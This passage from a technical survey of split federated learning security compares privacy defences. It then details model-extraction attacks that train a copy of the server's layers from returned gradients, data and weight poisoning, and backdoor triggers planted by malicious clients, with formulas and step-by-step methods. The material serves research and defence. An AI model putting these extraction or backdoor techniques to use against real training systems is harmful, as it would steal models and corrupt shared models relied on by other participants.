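The main server in SFL needs the result of *h* for every example, and it cannot get those results from a sum. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of 1 and −1, it gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1. If the server adds the inputs first, it gets ReLU(0) = 0. Even with a linear *h*, the sum would not reveal which prediction belongs to which label. Function secret sharing avoids this problem by removing the mask inside the computation instead of in a sum.

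Secure aggregation could probably compute the group averages in KD-UFSL without revealing individual smashed data to the parameter server, though *Guarding the Middle* does not propose this. The main server would then receive only the average, but *h* would still have to train on blended examples.

### Comparing the defences

The accuracy figures in this table come from different models and datasets, so the only rows that can be compared directly are NoPeek with ResSFL and noise with PM-SFL. A "no" in the last column means that the tests did not include an attack adapted to the defence.

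| Defence | Attacks tested | Accuracy lost | Added cost | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPeek, strongest setting | Inverse networks with client weights | 6.4 points, CIFAR-100 | Distance correlation for every batch | Yes |
| ResSFL | Inverse networks with client weights | 1 point, CIFAR-100 | 27% more client computation, plus preparation | Yes |
| Noise, *ε* = 0.1 | Matching gradients and smashed data | 12.5 points, CIFAR-100 | Little computation | No |
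| PM-SFL | Matching gradients and smashed data | 0.4 points, CIFAR-100 | Learning and drawing masks; smaller uploads | No |
| KD-UFSL | Inverse network | 2–2.5 points | A parameter server that does not collude | No |
| LightSplit | SDAR, FORA, UnSplit | 3–5 points, CIFAR-10; 3–8 points, CIFAR-100 | One matrix multiplication; 8 to 32 times less traffic | Partly: the attacker knows *R* |
| Homomorphic encryption (*Split Ways*) | None; relies on the encryption | 2.65%, plus the loss from a simpler model | Heavy computation; one linear layer on the server | No, but knowing the method does not reveal the key |
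| Function secret sharing (*Split Happens*) | None; security analysis covers PCAT and FORA | None compared with an earlier protocol | Two servers that do not collude; more computation and traffic than unencrypted training | No, but knowing the method does not reveal the mask |

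## Copying the server-side model through its gradients

Federated learning gives every client the whole model, but an SFL client holds only *g*. If it wants *h*, it has to build a substitute *ĥ* that works with *g*, which is called *model extraction*. The attacker may want a working model, or a close imitation of *h* for designing *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly so that the original model misclassifies them.

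Extraction attacks on online services usually work by submitting inputs and training a copy on the predictions that come back. An SFL server doesn't need to return predictions during training, so *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SFL as immune to those attacks. However, the server must return the gradient ∂*L*/∂*z*, and the client chooses the *z* and the label that produce it. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) showed that a malicious client can use these gradients to train a substitute. (Jingtao Li led both papers, as well as the work on ResSFL.) The attacker in *EMGAN* knows how the server's layers are arranged and the loss function, but not the weights.

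Some papers use "model stealing" for the opposite attack, in which the server copies the clients' layers. *Model Rake* (2025), for example, defends against a dishonest server.

### What a returned gradient gives away

If a model computes a single score *w* · *z*, the gradient of that score with respect to *z* is *w*. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), which studies services that publish gradients to explain their predictions, points out that one gradient therefore reveals the whole model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit such explanations, calls these explanations a "high-bandwidth" way to learn a model with secret weights.

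An SFL client receives the gradient of the loss, which also depends on how wrong the prediction was. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient for an example with label *y* is

*g_y* = *Jᵀ*(*p* − *e_y*)

where *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities, *e_y* has a 1 in position *y* and zeros elsewhere, and *J* records how much each class score changes when each number in *z* changes.

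The client can lie about *y*. Suppose it sends the same *z* ten times in one batch, once with each CIFAR-10 label. Subtracting one gradient from another cancels *p* and leaves the difference between two rows of *J*. The ten gradients also satisfy

Σ*_y* *p_y* *g_y* = 0

so the client can usually solve for the probabilities. Withholding the predictions therefore does not hide them from a client that is willing to send false labels. This follows from the chain rule, not from an experiment, and it assumes that the server's layers process each example separately. Batch normalisation, which rescales each example using statistics from the whole batch, would make the result inexact.

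If *h* is a single linear layer, *J* is its weight matrix and is the same for every *z*, so ten gradients are normally enough to build a copy that makes identical predictions. With more layers, *J* changes with *z*. Each set of gradients then describes *h* only near one point, and the attacker has to combine sets from different points to reconstruct the rest.

The U-shaped version should make extraction easier, because the server returns *u* = *h*(*z*) for every example and the client can train *ĥ* directly on pairs of *z* and *u*. This too is an inference, since *EMGAN*'s experiments use the ordinary version.

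### Five ways to train a copy

The 2023 paper proposes five attacks, which differ in the data the attacker has and in how they use the gradients. The "ME" in their names stands for model extraction.

| Attack | Data the attacker needs | How it uses the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | None | Adjusts noise images until the server's model assigns them to chosen classes, then trains *ĥ* on them |
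| GAN-ME | None | Trains a generator to produce such images on demand, then trains *ĥ* on its output |
| GM-ME | Images to send as queries | Trains *ĥ* to return the same gradients as *h* |
| Train-ME | A few labelled training images | Does not use them; trains *ĥ* on the images and labels |
| SoftTrain-ME | A few labelled training images | Uses them to replace each label with probabilities over the classes, then trains *ĥ* |

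In Craft-ME and GAN-ME, the client carries the returned gradient back through *g*, as in normal training, but continues until it reaches the image. The result shows how to change the image so that the server's model finds the chosen label more likely. GM-ME instead adjusts the weights of *ĥ* to minimise

‖∂*L*(*ĥ*(*z*), *y*)/∂*z* − ∂*L*(*h*(*z*), *y*)/∂*z*‖

The second term is the gradient that the server returned. The labels need not be correct, because *ĥ* should match *h* for any label.

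In the best-known result, a client copies five server-side layers of VGG-11 and reaches over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than two percentage points below the original model. The attack, Train-ME, uses no gradients. The attacker had 1,000 training images, and the clients and server were fine-tuning the model instead of training it from scratch. The result shows that someone who holds well-trained early layers needs few examples to replace the later ones, but it provides little evidence of how much the gradients leak.

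A thousand images is also a tenth of each client's data when five clients split CIFAR-10 equally. A client that trains honestly and keeps its data can run Train-ME after the last round without sending the server anything unusual.

*VMask* (2025) describes a similar attack, *model completion*, in vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different features of the same examples. The attacker adds new final layers to its own part of the model and trains the combined model on labelled and unlabelled examples. The attacker does this to infer private labels, but an SFL client could use unlabelled images in the same way to improve its copy of the server-side model.

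### Extraction while the model is still learning

The gradient-based attacks work much better in fine-tuning, where *h* barely changes, than in training from scratch. Li, Chen and colleagues sent the same query at different stages of training and found that the mean and spread of the returned gradients changed drastically. A gradient from the tenth epoch describes a different *h* from the one at the hundredth, so GM-ME has to fit one substitute to many different targets. An image that Craft-ME designs for an early *h* may be of little use with the final one. In training from scratch, the earlier gradient-based attacks produced copies more than 40 points less accurate than the target.

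*EMGAN* trains its substitute alongside the real model, whereas the earlier attacks began only after SFL training had finished. In each step, the attacker does the following.

1. It picks one of ten generators in turn, gives it random noise and a class label, and gets a synthetic image *x*_syn.
2. It mixes in a second image *x*₂, which is real if the attacker has any data and synthetic otherwise. The mixture is clip(*x*_syn + *αx*₂, −1, 1), where *α* is a random weight and clipping keeps the pixel values in range.
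3. It passes its images through the current *g* and trains *ĥ* on the resulting activations and labels.
4. It sends the same activations and labels to the server as if they were ordinary training data, and uses the returned gradients to improve the generator.

Several generators are necessary because a single one tended to produce nearly identical images for each class. Mixing adds more variety, and step 4 keeps the mixed images close to what the server's model recognises. Without step 4, mixing produced images that the server's model classified with low confidence, and the copy got worse.

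Starting early lets the substitute benefit from the changing target. The generators produce different images as *h* develops, so *ĥ* is trained on a wider range than it would be with a fixed target. In one comparison, a substitute learned more slowly from a changing *h* than from a fixed one but ended up more accurate. Substitutes that started 50, 100 or 150 epochs late improved quickly at first, then levelled off at a lower accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the early images are easy examples that prepare the substitute for harder ones.

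The table shows the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training from scratch. One of the five clients was the attacker, and the server held the last five of VGG-11's eleven layers. The target model's accuracy was about 90%.

| Attack | No images | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-ME | 45.5% | – | – | – |
| Train-ME | – | 71.7% | 80.8% | 83.4% |
| Train-ME, started with SFL training | – | 76.3% | 82.0% | 84.6% |
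| EMGAN | 81.3% | 83.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

The gradients are most valuable to an attacker with almost no data. With 200 images, EMGAN is only 1.3 points better than a version of Train-ME that starts early and doesn't use the gradients. A client with thousands of images of every class would probably gain even less from the gradients.

This changes when clients hold unequal data. When each client had images from only two of the ten classes, EMGAN with 50 real images produced a copy with 19.5% accuracy. A model that recognises only two of ten equally common classes can score at most 20%, so the copy had learned little beyond the attacker's own classes. EMGAN without real images reached 65.5%, because the attacker can generate images of any class. The target itself reached 63.3%, compared with 70.7% when the attacker trained on real images, so the synthetic data may also have harmed the target.

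The effect of adding clients is less clear. With 50 clients, EMGAN's copies reached about 88% accuracy both with and without real images, but those runs lasted 2,000 epochs instead of 200, and only some clients took part in each epoch. With ten clients all taking part in every epoch, accuracy was 78.3% with real images and 76.9% without, lower than with five clients. Longer training seems to help the attacker more than adding clients does.

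### How many layers the server keeps

Both papers' main results depend on the client holding much of the network. Li, Chen and colleagues chose the cut to protect the clients' images, using the fewest client layers for which the reconstruction error exceeded 0.025, which was six for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the client's share of the model at this and shallower cuts, calculated from the standard layer sizes for 32x32 images.

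| Client layers | Server layers | Client's share of weights | Client's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 46% | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 22% | 63% |
| 4 | 7 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 4% | 26% |
| 2 | 9 | 1% | 14% |

At the cut where EMGAN reaches 84%, the client does almost nine tenths of the work. A device that can do this much could nearly train the whole network, so it gains little from SFL. When Li, Chen and colleagues moved the cut from six client layers to three, the copies became much less accurate and agreed less often with the target's predictions. They also say the attack is limited when the server side has many layers or the task has many classes.

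One reason may be how the client-side and server-side parts of the model divide the task. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) argues that the clients' layers mainly extract features, while the server's layers map those features to labels. If SFL models work the same way, an attacker facing a shallow cut starts with simple features and must learn a long mapping from a few examples.

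The weak devices SFL was designed for would therefore hold too little of the model to copy the rest easily. But shallow cuts also expose the clients' images, and cuts deep enough to protect them from passive attacks reveal much of the model to the clients. A cut that moves deeper during training would give the client some of the server's layers directly.

### Defences and what they cost

Keeping fewer layers on the client is the simplest defence against extraction, if something else protects the images. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest combining a shallow cut with training that makes smashed data harder to invert. ResSFL uses such training, which lowers accuracy somewhat and takes extra preparation. Nobody appears to have measured how well EMGAN works against a model trained this way.

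The 2023 paper proposes *L1 regularisation*, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the client-side weights:

*L* = *L*_task + *λ* Σ |*w*|

The penalty pushes many weights towards zero, so *g* does less of the model's computation and is less useful to a thief. It also reduces the legitimate model's accuracy, by an amount that Li, Chen and colleagues call significant.

A server could limit how many gradients each client may request, but the limit would have to be high because honest clients need a gradient for every example in every epoch. With 10,000 images and 200 epochs, that is two million gradients. EMGAN makes its queries as part of normal training, so a limit that high would not affect it. A stricter limit would stop honest clients from training *g*. No limit on gradients can stop Train-ME.

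Li, Chen and colleagues tested a more selective rule, in which the server returns gradients only for losses above a set multiple of the average training loss. Synthetic images are designed to be easy for the model, so their losses are usually lower than those of honest clients' images. The rule reduced EMGAN's accuracy from 81% to 38% without real images, but only from about 84% to 75% with them. That 75% is close to Train-ME's accuracy with 50 images when it starts early, so the defence seems to remove little more than the benefit of the gradients.

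The rule fails when honest clients also have small datasets, as phones often do, because their losses can be just as low. An attacker might also evade it by sending one activation with all ten labels, as described earlier. Most of those labels are false and give a high loss, so the server would return most of the gradients. The published test does not include an attacker that adapts this way.

Adding noise to every gradient would be harder to evade, but honest clients would have to train on the same noise. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning*, alter the gradients to watermark *g*. Their server adds a small component that trains *g* to hide a secret string of bits in its activations, which would help the owner recognise a stolen copy and prove the theft but would not prevent it. Train-ME and EMGAN both keep the real *g*, so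 the watermark should survive in the copied model, although this is an inference.

A watermark in the server's own layers would probably not survive an extraction attack. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025) put one in the weights of the server's batch normalisation layers in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*. It remained readable after fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights) and quantisation (storing weights less precisely). These tests all modify the watermarked weights, whereas an extraction attack trains new weights that never contained the watermark.

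Nobody seems to have published a new test of gradient-based extraction from SFL in 2025 or 2026. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tests an attack on a finished model through its predictions. Its defence divides each real class into several pseudo-classes and keeps the mapping secret, so an outsider can't interpret the predictions. The attacker assigned the pseudo-classes to real classes at random, and its copies of the CIFAR-10 models scored 13% to 14%, slightly better than guessing. With 20 pseudo-classes, an attacker with a few dozen correctly labelled images could probably work out the mapping by submitting them and reading the predictions. An SFL client that labels its own training data would need to know the mapping from the start.

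## Poisoning by malicious clients

A malicious client can damage the model by corrupting what it contributes to training, which is called *poisoning*. In SFL, it can corrupt four things: its inputs, its labels, its smashed data and the client-side weights it uploads. *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) and *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026), which both propose defences, define the four changes as follows.

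| What the client changes | Formula | What it affects | Possible in federated learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | *x′* = *x* + *δ_x* | *h*, through the smashed data; *g*, through the client's own training | Yes |
| Labels | *y′* = (*y* + *δ_y*) mod *C* | *h*, through the loss; *g*, through the returned gradient | Yes |
| Smashed data | *z′* = *g*(*x*) + *δ_z* | *h* directly; *g*, through the returned gradient | No |
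| Client-side weights | *g_k′* = *g_k* + Δ | *g*, through averaging | Yes, for the whole model |

*C* is the number of classes, and "mod *C*" restarts the count at zero after *C* − 1, so a shifted label is still valid. An attacker can use several of these channels at once.

Only the smashed data has no counterpart in federated learning, where clients send no activations. An attacker has more freedom in choosing smashed data than in choosing inputs. The server cannot check *z*, so a client can send any activations that a poisoned image would produce, and many that no image would. Smashed data can also be arbitrarily large, unlike pixels, which have a fixed range. If the server's first layer computes *a* = *Wz* + *b*, the gradient for its weights is (∂*L*/∂*a*)*zᵀ*, so larger smashed data can cause a larger change to *W*, unless the server rescales what it receives.

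In the U-shaped version, the server updates *h* with a gradient that the client sends, so a malicious client could also poison training by sending any gradient it chose. The lists in *HealSplit* and *TOFD* do not include this attack. It follows from the protocol, but the experiments below do not test it, since they all use the ordinary version.

### Weight poisoning carried over from federated learning

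Researchers had studied weight poisoning in federated learning for years before anyone tried it on SFL. In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022), Momin Khan (not the Khan of *Split Ways*), Shejwalkar and colleagues expected it to work less well on SFL because an SFL client uploads only part of the model. They ran one of the strongest known attacks on both systems.

The attack targets servers that use *robust aggregation*, a rule for combining updates that limits the influence of outliers. Khan and colleagues tested two such rules, which treat each weight separately. The *trimmed mean* discards the *m* largest and *m* smallest values, where *m* is the number of malicious clients, and averages the rest. The *median* takes the middle value. The attacker sees the honest clients' updates and knows the rule. Each malicious client uploads

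*v*_mal = *v̄* − *γs*

where *v̄* is the average update and *s* is the standard deviation of the updates, both calculated for each weight. The attacker chooses *γ* to push the aggregated result as far as possible from *v̄*. If *γ* is too small, the upload does little harm, and if it is too large, the rule discards it.

In the main tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the server was honest. The table shows by how many percentage points the attack reduced accuracy. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes from about 3,500 writers. Each writer acts as a client, and 100 of them take part in each round.

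| Network and data | Aggregation rule | SFL, shallow cut | SFL, middle cut | SFL, deep cut | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 14.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Median | 6.8 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 29.4 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Median | 7.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 29.2 |
| Four-layer network, FEMNIST | Trimmed mean | 0 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
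| Four-layer network, FEMNIST | Median | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |

Khan and colleagues summarise this as SFL losing five times less accuracy than federated learning. That describes only the shallow cuts, where the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.2 to 5.8 times smaller. At the deep cuts, three of the four CIFAR-10 results were within about a percentage point of those for federated learning.

Their explanation is that a client with fewer weights gives the attacker fewer numbers to alter, and so less room to do harm without standing out. The damage did rise with the client's share of the weights, but the sizes fit less well. With standard layer sizes, the three VGG-11 cuts give the client about 1%, 10% and 46% of the weights. Under the trimmed mean, the attack did 31%, 87% and 98% of the damage it did in federated learning, so an attacker with about a tenth of the weights still did most of the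 damage. Another possible reason is that the honest server keeps training the later layers on the output of *g*, so it can partly adapt to a damaged *g* if it has enough layers left. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

Accuracy also depended on the share of malicious clients. It began to fall at 2% and fell sharply at 10%. At 30%, AlexNet split at the middle cut did no better than guessing. Raising the share from 10% to 15% lowered accuracy by another 11 points in federated learning but only 4 in SFL.

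The FEMNIST results, which look the most reassuring, come from a milder test. Khan and colleagues first attacked in every round, at the learning rate they had used for CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell below 10%. The table shows their second attempt, in which they lowered the learning rate to a tenth and began poisoning only after several clean rounds. The zero at the shallow cut therefore does not show that SFL generally resists the attack on such data.

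Khan and colleagues therefore recommend shallow cuts. As with the same advice against model extraction, something else then has to protect the clients' images.

### Poisoning both parts at once

Khan and colleagues attacked only the averaging of *g* and suggested smashed data as a target for later work. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023) took up this suggestion in *MISA* (short for "misalignment"). Their attack poisons *g* through the uploaded weights and *h* through the smashed data, so that the two parts no longer fit together.

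To poison *h*, the malicious clients pool their smashed data for each class and calculate its mean *z̄* and standard deviation *σ*. They replace each *z* with

*ẑ* = *λz* + (1 − *λ*)*z̄* − 1.5*σ*

With *λ* = 0.05, nearly all of the original example disappears. The server receives points that are almost identical within each class, shifted well away from the mean but still within the range of normal values. Exactly identical points would be easy to detect, but the small remainder of *z* makes these differ slightly.

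To poison *g*, the attackers start from the average of the honest clients' weights and add a change *γp*. They make this change as large as they can while keeping the result less of an outlier than the most unusual honest client. If *w_i* are the honest clients' weights, the malicious weights *w*_mal must satisfy

Σ*_i* ‖*w*_mal − *w_i*‖² ≤ max*_i* Σ*_j* ‖*w_i* − *w_j*‖²

The attackers use *Thompson sampling* to choose the direction *p* from three candidates used in earlier attacks. This method tries each option and increasingly favours those that have worked, measured here by how far the global model deviated from its course. They set the size *γ* with a coarse search followed by a finer one.

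Attackers can use MISA without knowing the server's aggregation rule, which makes it more realistic than the attack of Khan and colleagues. Wan and colleagues say that the attackers control only their own training and uploads, but the formula as written uses the honest clients' weights, which an SFL client never sees. The attackers could estimate those weights by first training honestly on their own data, though the estimate would be less accurate if they were few or had unusual data.

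The tests used CIFAR-10 and a network with five convolutional layers, cut after the third. Of the 100 clients, 20 were malicious, and the clients' data differed moderately. Besides the trimmed mean and the median, the tests included Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
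| Label flipping | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Attack of Khan and colleagues | 42.1 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| MISA, smashed data only | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| MISA, client-side weights only | 4.8 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| MISA, both | 15.2 | 33.0 | 37.9 |

The older attack already lowered accuracy by about 30 points under the trimmed mean and the median, so SFL was not robust at this cut even before MISA. MISA lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points more under those rules. Under Krum, the older attack did far more damage, reducing accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, but it was designed for the aggregation rule in use.

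The evidence for misalignment is mixed. Under Krum and the median, poisoning both parts together did 42% and 34% more damage, respectively, than the sum of the losses from poisoning each part alone. Under the trimmed mean, it did slightly less damage than the sum, and nearly all the damage came from poisoning the weights.

Wan and colleagues also moved the cut from the first convolutional layer to the fourth, and every attack they tested became stronger as the cut got deeper. MISA did the most damage at each cut. When they raised the share of malicious clients from 5% to 25%, the damage from MISA and the older attack grew substantially, with MISA ahead by about 5 points on average, while the damage from label flipping changed little.

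Khan and colleagues conclude that attacks are stronger when clients hold similar data. Wan and colleagues found that attacks are stronger when clients' data differs, although MISA still lowered accuracy by about 20 points when the data was almost evenly mixed. Their result is more convincing because they changed only how the data was distributed, whereas Khan and colleagues compared two datasets using a different network, learning rate and poisoning schedule for each.

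### How much harm smashed data does alone

MISA's fixed formula uses no information about what would hurt *h* most. The gradient that the server returns provides it, so a client can move its smashed data in the direction that raises the loss:

*z′* = *z* + *η* ∂*L*/∂*z*

where *η* sets the size of the step. The gradient for a batch arrives only after the client has sent the batch, so the client has to use earlier gradients. It sends the same images in every epoch, which means that it has an old gradient for each one.

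*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Wu et al., 2024) introduced an attack of this kind called *smash poisoning*. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes it as gradient ascent on the smashed data using past gradients. Wu et al. tested it on four datasets, alone and combined with poisoned inputs, labels or weights. They found that most of the attacks could disrupt a model that had already converged, or left lasting damage after the attack ended. They single out weight poisoning and the combinations of smash poisoning with weight or label poisoning, but not smash poisoning alone. They also found that changing the number of clients, the size of the bottleneck or the type of split could make SFL more robust.

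Xie and Lyu measured each channel separately. They trained ResNet-18 on MNIST with ten clients, two of them malicious, and the server used plain averaging.

| What the malicious clients poisoned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% |
| Smashed data | 96.9% |
| Labels | 79.2% |
| Client-side weights | 44.7% |
| Inputs | 10.1% |
| Labels and smashed data | 64.8% |
| Client-side weights and smashed data | 68.2% |
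| Inputs and smashed data | 9.2% |

Poisoned smashed data had no effect on its own but made poisoned labels considerably more harmful, which agrees with Wu and colleagues. Combining poisoned smashed data with poisoned weights seems to do less harm than poisoning weights alone, but that may be chance, because the result for weights alone varied by almost 20 points.

Malicious clients can do at least as much harm to *h* through smashed data as through poisoned inputs, because they can send the main server exactly the activations that those inputs would produce. The gap between 96.9% and 10.1% must therefore come from the choice of perturbation, or from the damage that poisoned inputs also do to *g*. The harm also depends on the aggregation rule. Under the median, the same smashed-data attack lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 68.6%.

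### Flipping labels

A malicious client can change labels without knowing anything about the model or modifying the training software. Aysha Thahsin Zahir Ismail and Raj Mani Shukla compared three ways of changing labels, first in a preprint, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023), and then in a journal article, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (2025).

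- In the *untargeted* attack, malicious clients give all their examples the same label. The method also allows random labels.
- In the *targeted* attack, they relabel only the class that the model recognises best, as the class it recognises second best.
- In the *distance-based* attack, they also relabel a single class, but they choose the new label by finding the example whose raw values differ most from those of the original.

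One test used MNIST, ten clients and a network of ten fully connected layers. The other used recordings of five types of heartbeat, five clients and a six-layer network. The articles give each loss as a percentage of the original accuracy. The table converts these losses to percentage points to match the results above.

| Data and client layers | Malicious clients | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
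|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 20% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 40% | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 40% | 10.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Heartbeats, 2 layers | 20% | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Heartbeats, 3 layers | 20% | 13.9 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Heartbeats, 2 layers | 40% | 55.0 | 5.7 | 12.2 |
| Heartbeats, 3 layers | 40% | 62.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |

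With only five clients, 20% is one hospital and 40% is two. The preprint's results for each class show that in one of the worst cases, with two client layers, the untargeted attack made the model assign most heartbeats to one class. The model found 97% of the heartbeats in that class, but only one in ten of its predictions of the class was right. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla say that the attackers used the label the model recognised best, but the model had recognised this class worst before the attack, so their description does not seem to match the experiment.

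Overall accuracy can hide the effect of a targeted attack. On MNIST with two client layers, more than a third of the images that the attacked model classified as 1 were other digits, compared with 2% before the attack. The model still correctly classified at least 82% of the images of each digit.

In almost every case, the deeper cut led to a larger loss. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, like Khan and colleagues, attribute this to the attacker having more room to act when the client holds more layers. This makes sense for weight poisoning, where the attacker chooses the weights it uploads, but a client that only changes labels does not choose any weights, wherever the cut is. In SFL-V1, which has the same update rule as federated learning, moving the cut should make no difference to label flipping under plain averaging. The measured differences may come from the way the server trained *h*, or from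 chance, since the tables give a single figure for each setting and no measure of variation.

### Which claims survive

The experiments differ too much for their numbers to show which attack is strongest.

| Study | Data | Clients | Malicious share | How the server trains *h* | Federated baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST | 100 per round | 20% in the main tests | One shared copy | Yes |
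| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 5–25% | Combines the clients' gradients | No |
| Zahir-Ismail and Shukla | MNIST, heartbeats | 10 and 5 | 20% and 40% | Combines the clients' parameters, as they describe it | No |
| Xie and Lyu, channel tests | MNIST | 10 | 20% | Combines the clients' updates | No |

Xie and Lyu flipped labels on MNIST with two malicious clients out of ten and measured a loss of almost 18 points. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla also flipped labels on MNIST with two malicious clients out of ten, but measured a loss of at most 1.7 points. The two studies used different networks and different rules for changing labels.

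MISA refutes the broad claim that SFL is robust to poisoning, which the deep-cut results of Khan and colleagues had already cast doubt on. It does not contradict the narrower finding that weight poisoning does less damage in SFL than in federated learning when the cut is shallow, because Wan and colleagues did not attack federated learning for comparison.

Under the SFL-V1 protocol, a client that poisons only its inputs or labels, and otherwise trains honestly, produces the same update as in federated learning. Splitting the model therefore gives no protection against either kind of poisoning. This settles part of the dispute, at least for SFL-V1, though it is an inference from the protocol that none of these studies tested.

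If the attacker can use every channel, federated learning gives it at least as much power as SFL-V1 does. A federated client has the whole model and can upload any weights, including those an SFL server would have reached after training on poisoned smashed data. The comparison holds whenever the server combines each weight separately, as it does with averaging, the trimmed mean and the median. The new channel gives an SFL attacker back some of the influence over *h* that it lost when the model was split, but it doesn't make SFL-V1 more vulnerable than federated learning. Measuring how much influence the attacker regains would require running an attack like MISA on SFL and an equally well-informed attack on federated learning, with the same network, data and clients.

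The argument does not apply to SFL-V2, because the server there has no separate copies of *h* whose average or median it could take. Given the forgetting that Tirana and colleagues measured, a malicious client may do more harm if it comes last in a round than if it comes first.

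## Hidden triggers planted by clients

Instead of lowering the model's accuracy, a malicious client can plant a backdoor. For example, a white square in the corner of an image might be the trigger that makes a traffic-sign classifier read every sign as a speed limit. If *F* is the clean model and *t* is the class the attacker has chosen, the backdoored model *F′* should satisfy

*F′*(*x*) = *t* if *x* contains the trigger, and *F*(*x*) otherwise.

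*Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and the *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to *t*. An effective backdoor keeps both high, so ordinary tests do not reveal it, whereas they reveal untargeted poisoning as a drop in accuracy.

Even a model without a backdoor can have an attack success rate above zero. In *SafeSplit* (2025), Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues put a red rectangle on CIFAR-10 test images. A clean model classified 10.5% of them as birds, the target class, partly because the rectangle covered some of the picture.

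### How the trigger crosses the cut

A client can plant a hidden trigger more easily than the dishonest server that Tajalli and colleagues tested, because the client controls the images. In ordinary SFL, the client also supplies the labels.

1. The client adds the trigger to some of its images and changes their labels to *t*.
2. It passes them through *g* and sends the smashed data and false labels to the main server.
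3. The server trains *h* as usual. The trigger leaves a similar pattern in the smashed data of every marked image, and *h* learns to associate that pattern with *t*.
4. The returned gradient trains the client's copy of *g* to pass the pattern on more clearly. The client uploads this copy, and averaging spreads part of the change to everyone.

The client also trains on unmarked images, which keeps clean accuracy high and strengthens the backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 test by Rieger and colleagues, the success rate was 89% when half of the malicious clients' data was poisoned, but only 24% when all of it was. They suggest that data with a single label causes changes that honest clients easily reverse. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the trigger was a striped background rather than an added mark, and the model learned to classify cars in front of it as birds.

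*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a stronger version, in which the client trains an extra network to tell clean from triggered smashed data. The client uses this network to make *g* place triggered examples in a separate region, where *h* can learn the association more easily.

A client can also put the trigger in the smashed data, by adding a fixed vector to *z* or replacing *z* with it. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), which proposes a defence for clients that hold different features, distinguishes these attacks from ones that alter the data. Attacks on the smashed data can work without false labels, because the server learns to associate the vector with class *t* even if the client attaches it only to examples that really belong to *t*. Khan and Michalas cite an attack of this kind, as well as VILLAIN, in which the client does not know the labels.

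Vector triggers seem less useful against SFL, though this is an inference. Someone has to supply the trigger when the finished model is in use. If the operator joins *g* and *h* and runs the whole model on images, nobody can insert a vector at the cut. The attacker would have to remain a client of a split model, or train *g* to produce the vector in response to a visible mark.

### Scaling up an update

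A federated learning client can train a backdoor into its copy of the whole model and then exaggerate the change. Suppose *K* clients have equal weight, the current model is *W*, and the attacker wants everyone to receive *W*\*. It uploads

*W* + *K*(*W*\* − *W*)

The server divides this change by *K* when it averages, so the new model is *W*\* plus the other clients' changes, which are small once training has nearly converged. A limit on the size of each update would block such a large upload.

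An SFL client can scale up only *g_k*. It can increase its influence on *h* by sending larger smashed data or, in the U-shaped version, larger gradients, but neither lets it choose the weights of *h*.

Another way to gain influence is to poison more often or with more clients. In federated learning, *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026) found that adding attackers raised the success rate in all 30 settings where it measured the effect, by averages of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. In a setting with scaled updates, one attacker that poisoned four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers. The total amount of poisoning seems to matter more than how many clients do it.

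### Comparing the server's layers after each turn

SafeSplit is a server-side defense for U-shaped split learning in which clients take turns training. Each client starts from its predecessor's weights, so an undetected backdoor passes to every later client. The server therefore checks its layers between turns. It keeps the last *N* versions of *h*, where *N* is the number of clients. SafeSplit assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

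1. **Frequency.** The server computes the change *h_i* − *h*_(*i*−1) made in each turn. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the change as a sum of waves, and the server keeps the low-frequency part. Each version's score is its total distance from the *N*/2 + 1 most similar changes.
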